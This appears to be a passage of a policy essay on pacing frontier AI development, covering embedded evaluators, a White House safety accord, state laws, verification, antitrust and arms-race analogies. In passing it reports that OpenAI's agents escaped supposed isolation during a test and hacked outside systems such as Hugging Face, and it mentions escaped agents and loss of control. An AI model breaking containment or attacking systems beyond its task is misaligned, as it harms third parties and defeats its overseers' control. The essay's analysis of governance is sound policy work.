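Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thinks such evaluators will achieve little. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who sit inside banks, but banks accept supervisors because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. Karpf also asks who will pay the evaluators. He expects that those who earn a fifth as much as the employees beside them will eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic, while those who earn the same will depend on people who have invested in the company. He thinks they will be more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that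 approved the books of the fraudulent energy company Enron.

METR's investigators published very unflattering findings about OpenAI's agents after the Hugging Face attack, so outsiders without legal powers can be useful. But their visit was short, and OpenAI set the limits on it. An evaluator based permanently at a company would see more, but would still have to leave if the company withdrew its invitation.

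Karpf argues more broadly that the company winning the race should not write its rules. He believes Amodei is sincere, but notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's public share sale. Altman said OpenAI would delay its own share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions", but the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time.

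### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and the heads or senior executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the term that Trump ordered federal agencies to use for AI that day.) Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes its four layers of control:

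| Layer | Who is responsible | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The company | Monitors its models' abilities and alignment in training and use, and keeps them from hacking systems in unintended ways |
| 2 | An internal team | Makes sure these controls work and that someone fixes any problems |
| 3 | An outside auditor or evaluator | Assesses independently whether the controls work |
| 4 | An independent committee of the board | Receives reports from all of them and makes sure that problems get fixed |

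With these layers in place, a second team or an outsider might have noticed in July that OpenAI was wrong to believe it had isolated its agents. But better checks might not have been enough. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A board committee helps in such a case only if it is willing to overrule the executives.

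The accord does not limit the speed of AI development. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that it creates no new regulatory requirements. The companies agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and the text allows for the possibility of later laws. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

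Most of the duties a court can enforce come from state laws. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes the Illinois law, and the trade publication The Paypers describes the New York and California laws.

| Measure | Legal force | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | None | Access that the company can withdraw |
| OpenAI's pauses | None | Nothing further; both are over |
| White House accord | None | The four layers of control |
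| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | Law | A published safety framework, and incident reports within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Law | A published safety framework, and incident reports within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Law | Similar duties, with yearly independent audits from 2028 |

These laws require companies to describe and report risks, but they do not regulate the pace of development. The US government acted much faster in June with its order against Claude Fable 5, but the order applied to one company and lasted 18 days.

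### The five principles of November

In November Amodei proposed a federal law. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, bases it on five principles:

1. Developers assess the risks of their models.
2. They test the models and submit to audits.
3. They admit embedded evaluators.
4. A speed limit prevents full recursive self-improvement.
5. The law paces the frontier as a whole.

The third principle would turn Anthropic's own promise into a duty for everyone, which partly answers Karpf. He would still object that Anthropic wants the government to require what Anthropic already does. But Amodei would also let states pass stricter laws in most areas and keep companies liable for negligence even if they comply with the federal law. Those positions are hard to explain as self-interest because they expose Anthropic to more regulation and more lawsuits.

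Amodei still considers stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable. He relies partly on a "Race to the Top," in which a company adopts a responsible practice and its rivals copy it. When someone joins Anthropic because of such a practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that, almost without fail, those companies become much more interested after a few people do this. He admits that the method works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the field.

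Companies can match each other on safety as well as capability, as they did when they rushed to promise embedded evaluators. But companies that copy each other's precautions can all end up with inadequate ones. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) makes this objection in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, where he considers Anthropic's "top" still "woefully inadequate". He argues that Anthropic is racing to build superintelligence in order to lead the race on safety, and that it draws its rivals into both races. He adds that Anthropic could set a good example from second place.

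Mowshowitz supports much of the proposed law, including Amodei's positions on state laws and liability. They disagree mainly about the size of the danger. Amodei believes careful work can make the risks very small. If he is right, copying the most careful company is a sensible plan. If even that company does not know how to control a much more capable model, better habits will not be enough, and safety will depend mostly on the speed limit.

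### Washington and Beijing

Trump responded to the September essay by saying the United States was leading China and that "whoever wins AI wins". He conceded that "we could put guardrails", but complained that negative forces were warning of things that would not happen. Leicht thought Trump had no interest in making pacing a legal requirement or extending it to other countries.

The two governments were nevertheless talking. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was to lead the American side of a dialogue on AI in September. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, did not expect a treaty from it, but urged both sides to share their fears about losing control of AI and begin discussing how to moderate the pace of development. Around the time of Xi Jinping's state visit that month, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and to encourage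 further cooperation. Amodei applauded both steps in November. A hotline could help by keeping one country from mistaking the other's escaped AI agents for a deliberate attack, but it does not slow AI development.

China's foreign ministry called the essay "fearmongering", and its commerce ministry called it proof that the United States was seeking "technological hegemony" (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, complained that Amodei wanted China to cooperate while he tried to hold the country back.

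State media had reasons to emphasize this complaint, but it is fair. Amodei hopes that export controls will let the United States negotiate from strength. China would then have to accept a slower pace while it was behind, much as Churchill's naval holiday would have frozen Britain's lead over Germany. Japan accepted a smaller fleet in 1922, but it got limits on American and British bases in return. Amodei's three steps offer China a lower risk of disaster, a benefit everyone would share, but no obvious concession to China in particular.

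Some Chinese developers also distrust those calling for a slowdown. Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, translates a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who expects AI to do his job as well as he does within a year. Liu sees no point in slowing down, because other companies' models would replace him anyway. Anthropic reasons the same way about a pause by one company. Liu especially does not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI, which he thinks should be cheap and open to everyone.

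Singer thinks China's position could change as its companies see evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models. This is plausible, since OpenAI and Anthropic became more interested in pacing after they had incidents.

### The antitrust obstacle

If American developers agreed to slow down, they might be breaking US antitrust law, which forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Companies that jointly hold back their products look much like a cartel.

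Good intentions are not a reliable defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' society that forbade its members to compete on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court rejected the idea that competition itself was the problem. Courts have reason to be suspicious, because companies can also agree to delay something the public needs. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of conspiring to hold back devices that reduced pollution.

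A company can avoid antitrust risk by acting alone, as OpenAI did with its pauses and Anthropic with its evaluators. Agreeing on safety tests is less risky than agreeing on release dates. Amodei acknowledges that some of the most useful coordination is "legally challenging" and needs the government's support. Congress could exempt such coordination from antitrust law, or it could impose the same speed limit on every company, so they would not need to agree on one.

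Without such a law, the companies' ability to coordinate depends largely on the president. Leicht reports that some people think Trump could use antitrust law to stop them. Trump is unlikely to do so over the safety meetings set out in an accord he signed, but the accord does not exempt an agreement to slow development from antitrust law.

### How anyone could check

Nearly 1,400 employees of frontier developers signed a statement calling for tools to pace automated AI research deliberately. Singer considers verification tools essential because companies and governments trust each other so little, but warns that the science is at an early stage and nobody yet knows what is technically possible.

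Evaluators embedded in a company could compare its statements with its internal models, logs and messages. They could see whether a training run was going ahead during a supposed pause. A limit on the speed of development would be harder to check, because a developer can improve a model by finding a better method as well as by doing a larger training run.

Governments are unlikely to give a rival's inspectors that much access, so treaty proposals focus on chips. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) sets out an agreement to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). The agreement would cover any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A technical body would track the chips and verify their use. A council, initially made up of the United States and China, would approve inspections of suspicious sites and make decisions only unanimously.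 If that rule also applied to inspections, either country could block one on its own territory.

The threshold is so low that the treaty would cover thousands of ordinary businesses, since Hyperstack used 32 H100 chips just to run Kimi K3. The Washington naval treaty had to cover only a few shipyards. A higher threshold would be easier to police but would make training easier to hide. An inspector could count a battleship's guns from the quay, but would need access to a data centre's software to tell whether its chips were training a new model or answering customers' questions.

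A treaty also has to survive a country's departure. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) allows for withdrawal in extraordinary circumstances. After Japan gave notice that it was leaving the naval treaty, its rivals had two years to respond before the limits lapsed. A country that left an AI treaty with its chips in working order could resume training almost at once, so the others would need to be ready to do the same.

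Amodei accepts that verification is the main difficulty. He would want a global agreement to be either highly verifiable or so narrow that cheating would not be catastrophic. In an interview, he said he thought the United States and China could probably sign a ban on using AI to make biological weapons for terrorists. Both governments would have reason to comply even without verification, because neither wants terrorists to have such weapons. With an agreement to slow down, however, each would gain from cheating if the other complied.

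## Whether competition between AI companies is an arms race

People who want a treaty to slow AI development think of AI as something like a weapon. American antitrust law treats it as a product that companies are supposed to compete to improve. The disagreement matters to a developer deciding whether to copy a rival, because copying a product has different benefits and drawbacks from copying a weapon.

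### A product or a weapon

James Lewis, who writes on technology for the think tank CEPA, considers the phrase "AI arms race" intellectually lazy. In his view, AI is a software tool that is hard to make lethal, and dozens of private companies are developing it for profit. Observers could follow the naval race by counting battleships, but Lewis thinks revenue and market share are the best measures of success in AI. He notes that nobody spoke of an internet arms race, though the internet changed a great deal.

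Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe give a theoretical reason for thinking this way. They compare AI with electricity, a general-purpose technology that is useful in almost every industry. Countries benefit from such a technology as it spreads through their economies. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) conclude from their work that a country can remain competitive without being at the forefront, as long as progress is gradual. On this view, a developer that copies a rival mostly gives buyers something cheaper or better, as Moonshot did when it charged half of Anthropic's price.

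The historian Niall Ferguson disagrees. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026), he describes two "barely controlled" races, one between about five companies and the other between the United States and China. He likens the companies to the five Mafia families in *The Godfather*, who fight over the new narcotics trade while the authorities look on. He regards Project Glasswing as a threat to Anthropic's rivals, disguised as a precaution.

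The Mafia comparison is unfair in places. Google was one of Anthropic's partners in Glasswing, and California's safety law had been in force for five months when Ferguson wrote. But Lewis's argument that AI is not a weapon does not rule out an arms race, since Russia's new railways were not weapons either and they still alarmed the German General Staff.

If an arms race is a competition in weapons, most competition between AI companies is not an arms race. When Google matches an OpenAI chatbot, no army becomes stronger or weaker. The term fits better when armed forces start using the same models.

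### What falling behind costs a company

AI developers have a constant reason to match each other, because a company with an inferior product starts losing sales almost at once. But their survival seldom depends on matching any particular advance immediately, since a company can usually win its customers back. A navy with inferior ships, by contrast, may suffer nothing for years if nobody attacks it, but it can lose a war in one battle.

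Investors make it harder to wait. Ferguson considers forecasts that Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle will spend between $4 trillion and $9 trillion on equipment and buildings over five years, more and more of it borrowed. If investors want a return of 10 percent, the higher figure requires

yearly profit = 10% × $9 trillion = $900 billion

Ferguson puts the revenue needed to earn that at $2.7 trillion a year. By the same reasoning, the lower figure requires about $1.2 trillion. A company with such commitments can hardly justify to its lenders waiting a year to see how a rival's product turns out. The Royal Navy could wait to see how Gloire turned out because nobody expected Warrior to make a profit.

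Copying a rival also wastes less in business than in military competition. British and German dreadnoughts largely cancelled each other out, so both countries spent heavily for little extra safety. But when two AI companies each build a good model, the customers of both get something useful.

But the benefits to customers do not protect anyone else. Hugging Face was not taking part in the test that led OpenAI's agents to attack it. The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage argues that competition for customers can also make companies less careful, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He writes that two years earlier, companies sometimes held back a finished model for many months, but by the time he wrote, outside testers typically got between a few days and a few weeks. He attributes some of this change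 to better procedures and the rest to competition. If he is right, developers can cut corners as Armstrong and colleagues' race model predicts, even when nobody is building a weapon.

### When a commercial lead becomes a military one

Governments can buy commercial models too. Ferguson quotes a newspaper report that the Pentagon used Anthropic's Claude, together with a data system from Palantir, in its 2026 war with Iran. The Pentagon said it struck more than 2,000 targets in four days. Ferguson thinks such reports almost certainly exaggerate AI's contribution but still frighten America's adversaries.

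Ferguson worries that China might act before its disadvantage grows. Most of the world's best chips come from Taiwan, which China claims. He suggests that China might not need to invade if it asserted a right to collect customs duties on Taiwan's imports and dared the United States to resist. He wants the American and Chinese governments to negotiate limits on AI, which he thinks would also make the companies less ruthless.

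Some people at OpenAI agree that a general-purpose technology can upset the balance of power. In *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) cite as an example the marine chronometer, a clock that let merchant sailors work out their longitude. European navies used it to reach countries that had previously been safe from them. The paper then describes a scenario in which AI makes research on undersea sensors ten times as fast from 2030. By 2040 scientists would have made a century's progress, and navies might be able to find nuclear-armed submarines, which are safe only while hidden.

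James Fearon, another contributor to the collection, doubts that AI would make a successful first strike possible. The attacker could never test its plan under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably or find other ways to deliver them. He is more worried that AI will help small groups make biological or chemical weapons.

Armed forces also have to learn to use what companies sell them. Several of the experts Pruet and colleagues interviewed thought this would determine AI's military effect. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, compared a military that cannot absorb AI to someone at a feast with a wired jaw. The Royal Navy similarly struggled to absorb the aircraft carrier. A developer's three-month lead could easily disappear before an army changed its training to take advantage of it. Hacking is probably an exception, because a small team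 of specialists can start using a better model within days.

### Whether a faster race could be safer

The political scientist Sarah Kreps makes the best case for developing AI faster. Her chapter is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which she defines as AI that can reason, learn and plan by itself across many subjects. She thinks the most dangerous time is before AGI arrives, when governments cannot tell what their rivals' systems can do and so assume the worst. The United States and the Soviet Union were similarly uncertain about each other between 1945 and 1962, and had repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Faster development would shorten the dangerous period before AGI, provided that rivals could see each other's progress.

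Kreps adds that AGI could help prevent wars. A government could use it to simulate how an adversary would interpret a blockade, or how sanctions would affect its own economy. If both sides' systems made roughly similar forecasts, diplomats would have a common starting point. She does not expect anyone to publish their secrets, but test results, the size of computing clusters and their electricity use might reveal enough.

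This is a better argument for racing than the usual one, because it doesn't require anyone to win. But it does require development to be both fast and visible. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that a race gives everyone a reason to hide their work. Kreps admits that a state open about its progress may lose out to a secretive one. In 2026 the leading companies' strongest models were unreleased, so rivals could not test them.

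Knowing more about a rival does not always calm people. In 1914, the German generals wanted to fight sooner because they had a fairly good idea of when Russia would be stronger.

Kreps also assumes that AGI is 15 to 30 years away. Brundage predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost any economically valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. If he is nearly right, the uncertain period will be short anyway, and going faster would mainly leave less time for safety work.

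### Whether racing defeats its own purpose

Katzke and Futerman accept, for the sake of argument, what supporters of a race to superintelligence believe. The first country to build it would gain a decisive military advantage, so great that not even nuclear weapons could deter that country. They then argue that if this is true, racing is extremely dangerous, for three reasons:

1. A rival that expects to be at the winner's mercy has good reason to attack the project before it succeeds. Keeping the work secure makes this worse, because a rival that can steal it has less need to attack.
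2. Losing control of a system that could defeat any army would be a catastrophe. To give one country such an advantage, the system would probably have to improve very suddenly, leaving little time to learn how to control it.
3. The few people in charge of the system would have the same advantage over their own country. An American victory could therefore end the democracy that the race was meant to defend.

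A government might understand all this and still race. In Katzke and Futerman's example, the United States thinks it has a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if the United States does not. If the two outcomes are equally bad, building is the better choice. They answer that each side would prefer to stop if it could trust the other to stop too. They call this a trust dilemma, which has the same structure as Jervis's Stag Hunt. The table uses their illustrative numbers, and higher numbers are better, unlike in the earlier table of two rivals arming.

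| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | A: 10, B: 10 | A: 0, B: 2 |
| A races | A: 2, B: 0 | A: 1, B: 1 |

How much trust would be enough? Suppose A thinks B will hold back with probability *p*. Then

value of holding back = 10*p*

value of racing = 2*p* + 1 × (1 − *p*) = 1 + *p*

Holding back is better if *p* is greater than 1/9, or about 11 percent. Katzke and Futerman conclude that inspections could prevent a race even if they were far from perfect.

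The result depends heavily on how much a country would value winning alone. If winning alone were worth 9 instead of 2, *p* would have to exceed 50 percent. If it were worth more than 10, the game would be a Prisoner's Dilemma, and no amount of trust would be enough. A government that felt sure it could control its superintelligence might well value victory that highly.

The argument is also about a race for dominance, not ordinary competition. Katzke and Futerman say that a country can try to stay ahead in technology generally without racing to superintelligence. If rivals keep catching up within months, no one gains a decisive advantage, so there is less reason to race or attack. For a company, copying a reasoning model to keep its customers is much less dangerous than the race they describe.

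### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose another way to prevent anyone from winning such a race, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. The name comes from mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other would destroy it in return. If a state tried to use AI to dominate the others, its rivals would sabotage the project. They could begin in secret, move on to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb the data centres. Knowing this, no state would try. A state would therefore counter a rival's superintelligence by threatening sabotage instead of building its own.

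The proposal is attractive partly because each side would slow the other down instead of speeding itself up, as *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, points out. The threat would also be aimed at people who could respond to it. Although nobody could have deterred OpenAI's agents in July, a threat might deter a government that is deciding whether to build something much more powerful.

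*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, an essay from AI Frontiers, raises the most serious objection, that a rival's AI progress is hard to observe. A nuclear attack is hard to miss, but an AI project can make its most important progress inside a data centre that looks like any other. A state may therefore act too late if it waits for proof, or attack a harmless project if it acts on suspicion. *the jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong*, a post on LessWrong, argues that this kind of uncertainty makes miscalculation more likely and that the threats would never settle into a stable balance.

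Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that sabotage may stop working if developers learn to protect their projects from hackers and saboteurs, leaving only the threat of missiles. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States starting a war with a nuclear power over something that looks harmless. They think this could change if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

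Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the research organization RAND object that such threats are "unilateral and coercive". AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* replies that the state seeking total dominance is the aggressor and its rivals would be defending themselves. But it concedes that people do not yet widely regard building superintelligence as a grave provocation. Until they do, a government could provoke its rivals without realizing it.

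In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford writes that mutual sabotage depends on the belief that whoever builds superintelligence first could dominate the world. Governments would need to believe this firmly to risk a war over it.

### Racing a rival who is not racing

Haydn Belfield warns in *Are you really in a race?* that well-meaning people have more than once rushed to build terrible weapons because they wrongly thought an enemy was doing the same. These are his main examples:

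| What people feared | What they did | What the rival was doing |
|---|---|---|
| A German atomic bomb | The United States built its own, spending up to 0.4 percent of GDP a year | Germany decided against a full programme in June 1942 |
| Hundreds of Soviet long-range bombers, 1954-57 | The United States built up a fleet of more than 2,500 | The Soviet Union had 30 M-4 bombers in 1956, and they could not reach the mainland United States |
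| Hundreds of Soviet missiles by about 1960 | The United States rushed to build missiles | The Soviet Union had four in 1961 |
| Secret American biological weapons, 1970s | The Soviet Union ran the largest such programme in history | The United States had given up its programme in 1969 |

Germany gave up on building an atomic bomb partly because it would have taken three or four years, too long to affect the war. Belfield thinks the American project may have brought nuclear weapons forward by a decade. That is a guess, but the project certainly helped the Soviet Union, whose spies learned a great deal from it.

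He advises experts to make sure that a race really exists, to be wary when people insist on secrecy, and not to give up their influence too easily. Albert Einstein urged President Roosevelt to act in 1939 and later called doing so the greatest mistake of his life.

This is easier to say in hindsight. In 1942 the Americans did not know what Germany had decided, and a German monopoly on the bomb would have been dreadful. Belfield also acknowledges that intelligence can underestimate a rival, as when the United States expected the Soviet Union to take ten years to build a bomb.

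The Dreadnought programme, which he suggests as a possible case in which intelligence was right, shows that a country can be right that it is in a race and still badly misjudge how fast its rival is moving. Germany was building a fleet against Britain, but much more slowly than the Admiralty feared in 1909.

Rendall and colleagues see little sign in the Chinese government's public statements and actions that China is racing to superintelligence. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who finds that the story of such a race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Many of these people work for technology companies, which benefit if the US government fears falling behind. The United States has not consistently acted as if it were racing either, since it has allowed Nvidia to sell some powerful chips to China.

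Public statements are weak evidence of whether a government is racing, because it could be doing so in secret. Chinese companies are clearly competing with American ones, but that does not show that the Chinese government is trying to build superintelligence first. Amodei's plan depends on what Chinese developers would do if American ones slowed down, so this evidence deserves more attention than he gives it. Rendall and colleagues add that if Americans keep talking about a race, China may feel forced to join one.

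### Nuclear comparisons and 1914

Belfield's examples are mostly nuclear, as are most comparisons between AI and weapons. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) argues that these comparisons are misguiding AI policy. In 2024 a commission advising the US Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AGI, and the energy secretary, Chris Wright, later called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2".

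Gibbons finds the comparison useful in one respect. The head of an AI company can decide alone to release a dangerous model, just as an American president can order a nuclear attack without anyone else's agreement. But unlike a nuclear weapon, which kills directly, a released model causes harm later, through people who choose to misuse it. She quotes two experts who find nothing involving nuclear weapons comparable to releasing a powerful tool that anyone can use and improve.

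That objection applies equally to comparisons with the naval race before 1914. Britain sold battleships to Brazil, but no navy made working dreadnoughts available to the public, whereas anyone can download an open-weight model. The lessons of industrial-age arms races are therefore least reliable for these models.

Her point about lone decision-makers, by contrast, suggests that a comparison with 1914 may make AI development look more deliberate than it is. Before 1914, governments usually needed parliament to approve the money for a new fleet or a larger army, which gave opponents a chance to object and rivals some warning. The head of an AI company can release a model without parliamentary approval.

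The Manhattan Project was also a single secret government programme with one goal. The decades before 1914 are a better match for competition between AI companies, because several rivals kept improving their weapons and copying one another, and private firms such as Krupp and Armstrong did much of the work. However, those firms sold their warships and heavy guns to governments, not to millions of ordinary customers.

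Tooze (2026), in *Against historic normalization*, complains more broadly that people tend to choose historical comparisons with reassuring endings. The nuclear arms race, for instance, ended without a nuclear war. The arms race before 1914 ended in war, but a reader who stopped at Britain's victory over the French ironclads in 1864 would be reassured.

The opposite mistake is to assume that disaster is certain. *Today's AI Threat*, published by CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford University, warns that equating AI with nuclear attack encourages the all-or-nothing thinking that made the nuclear arms race so dangerous. Comparisons with 1914 can also encourage such thinking if they lead American or Chinese leaders to conclude, as Moltke did, that a country losing its lead has to act before it is too late.
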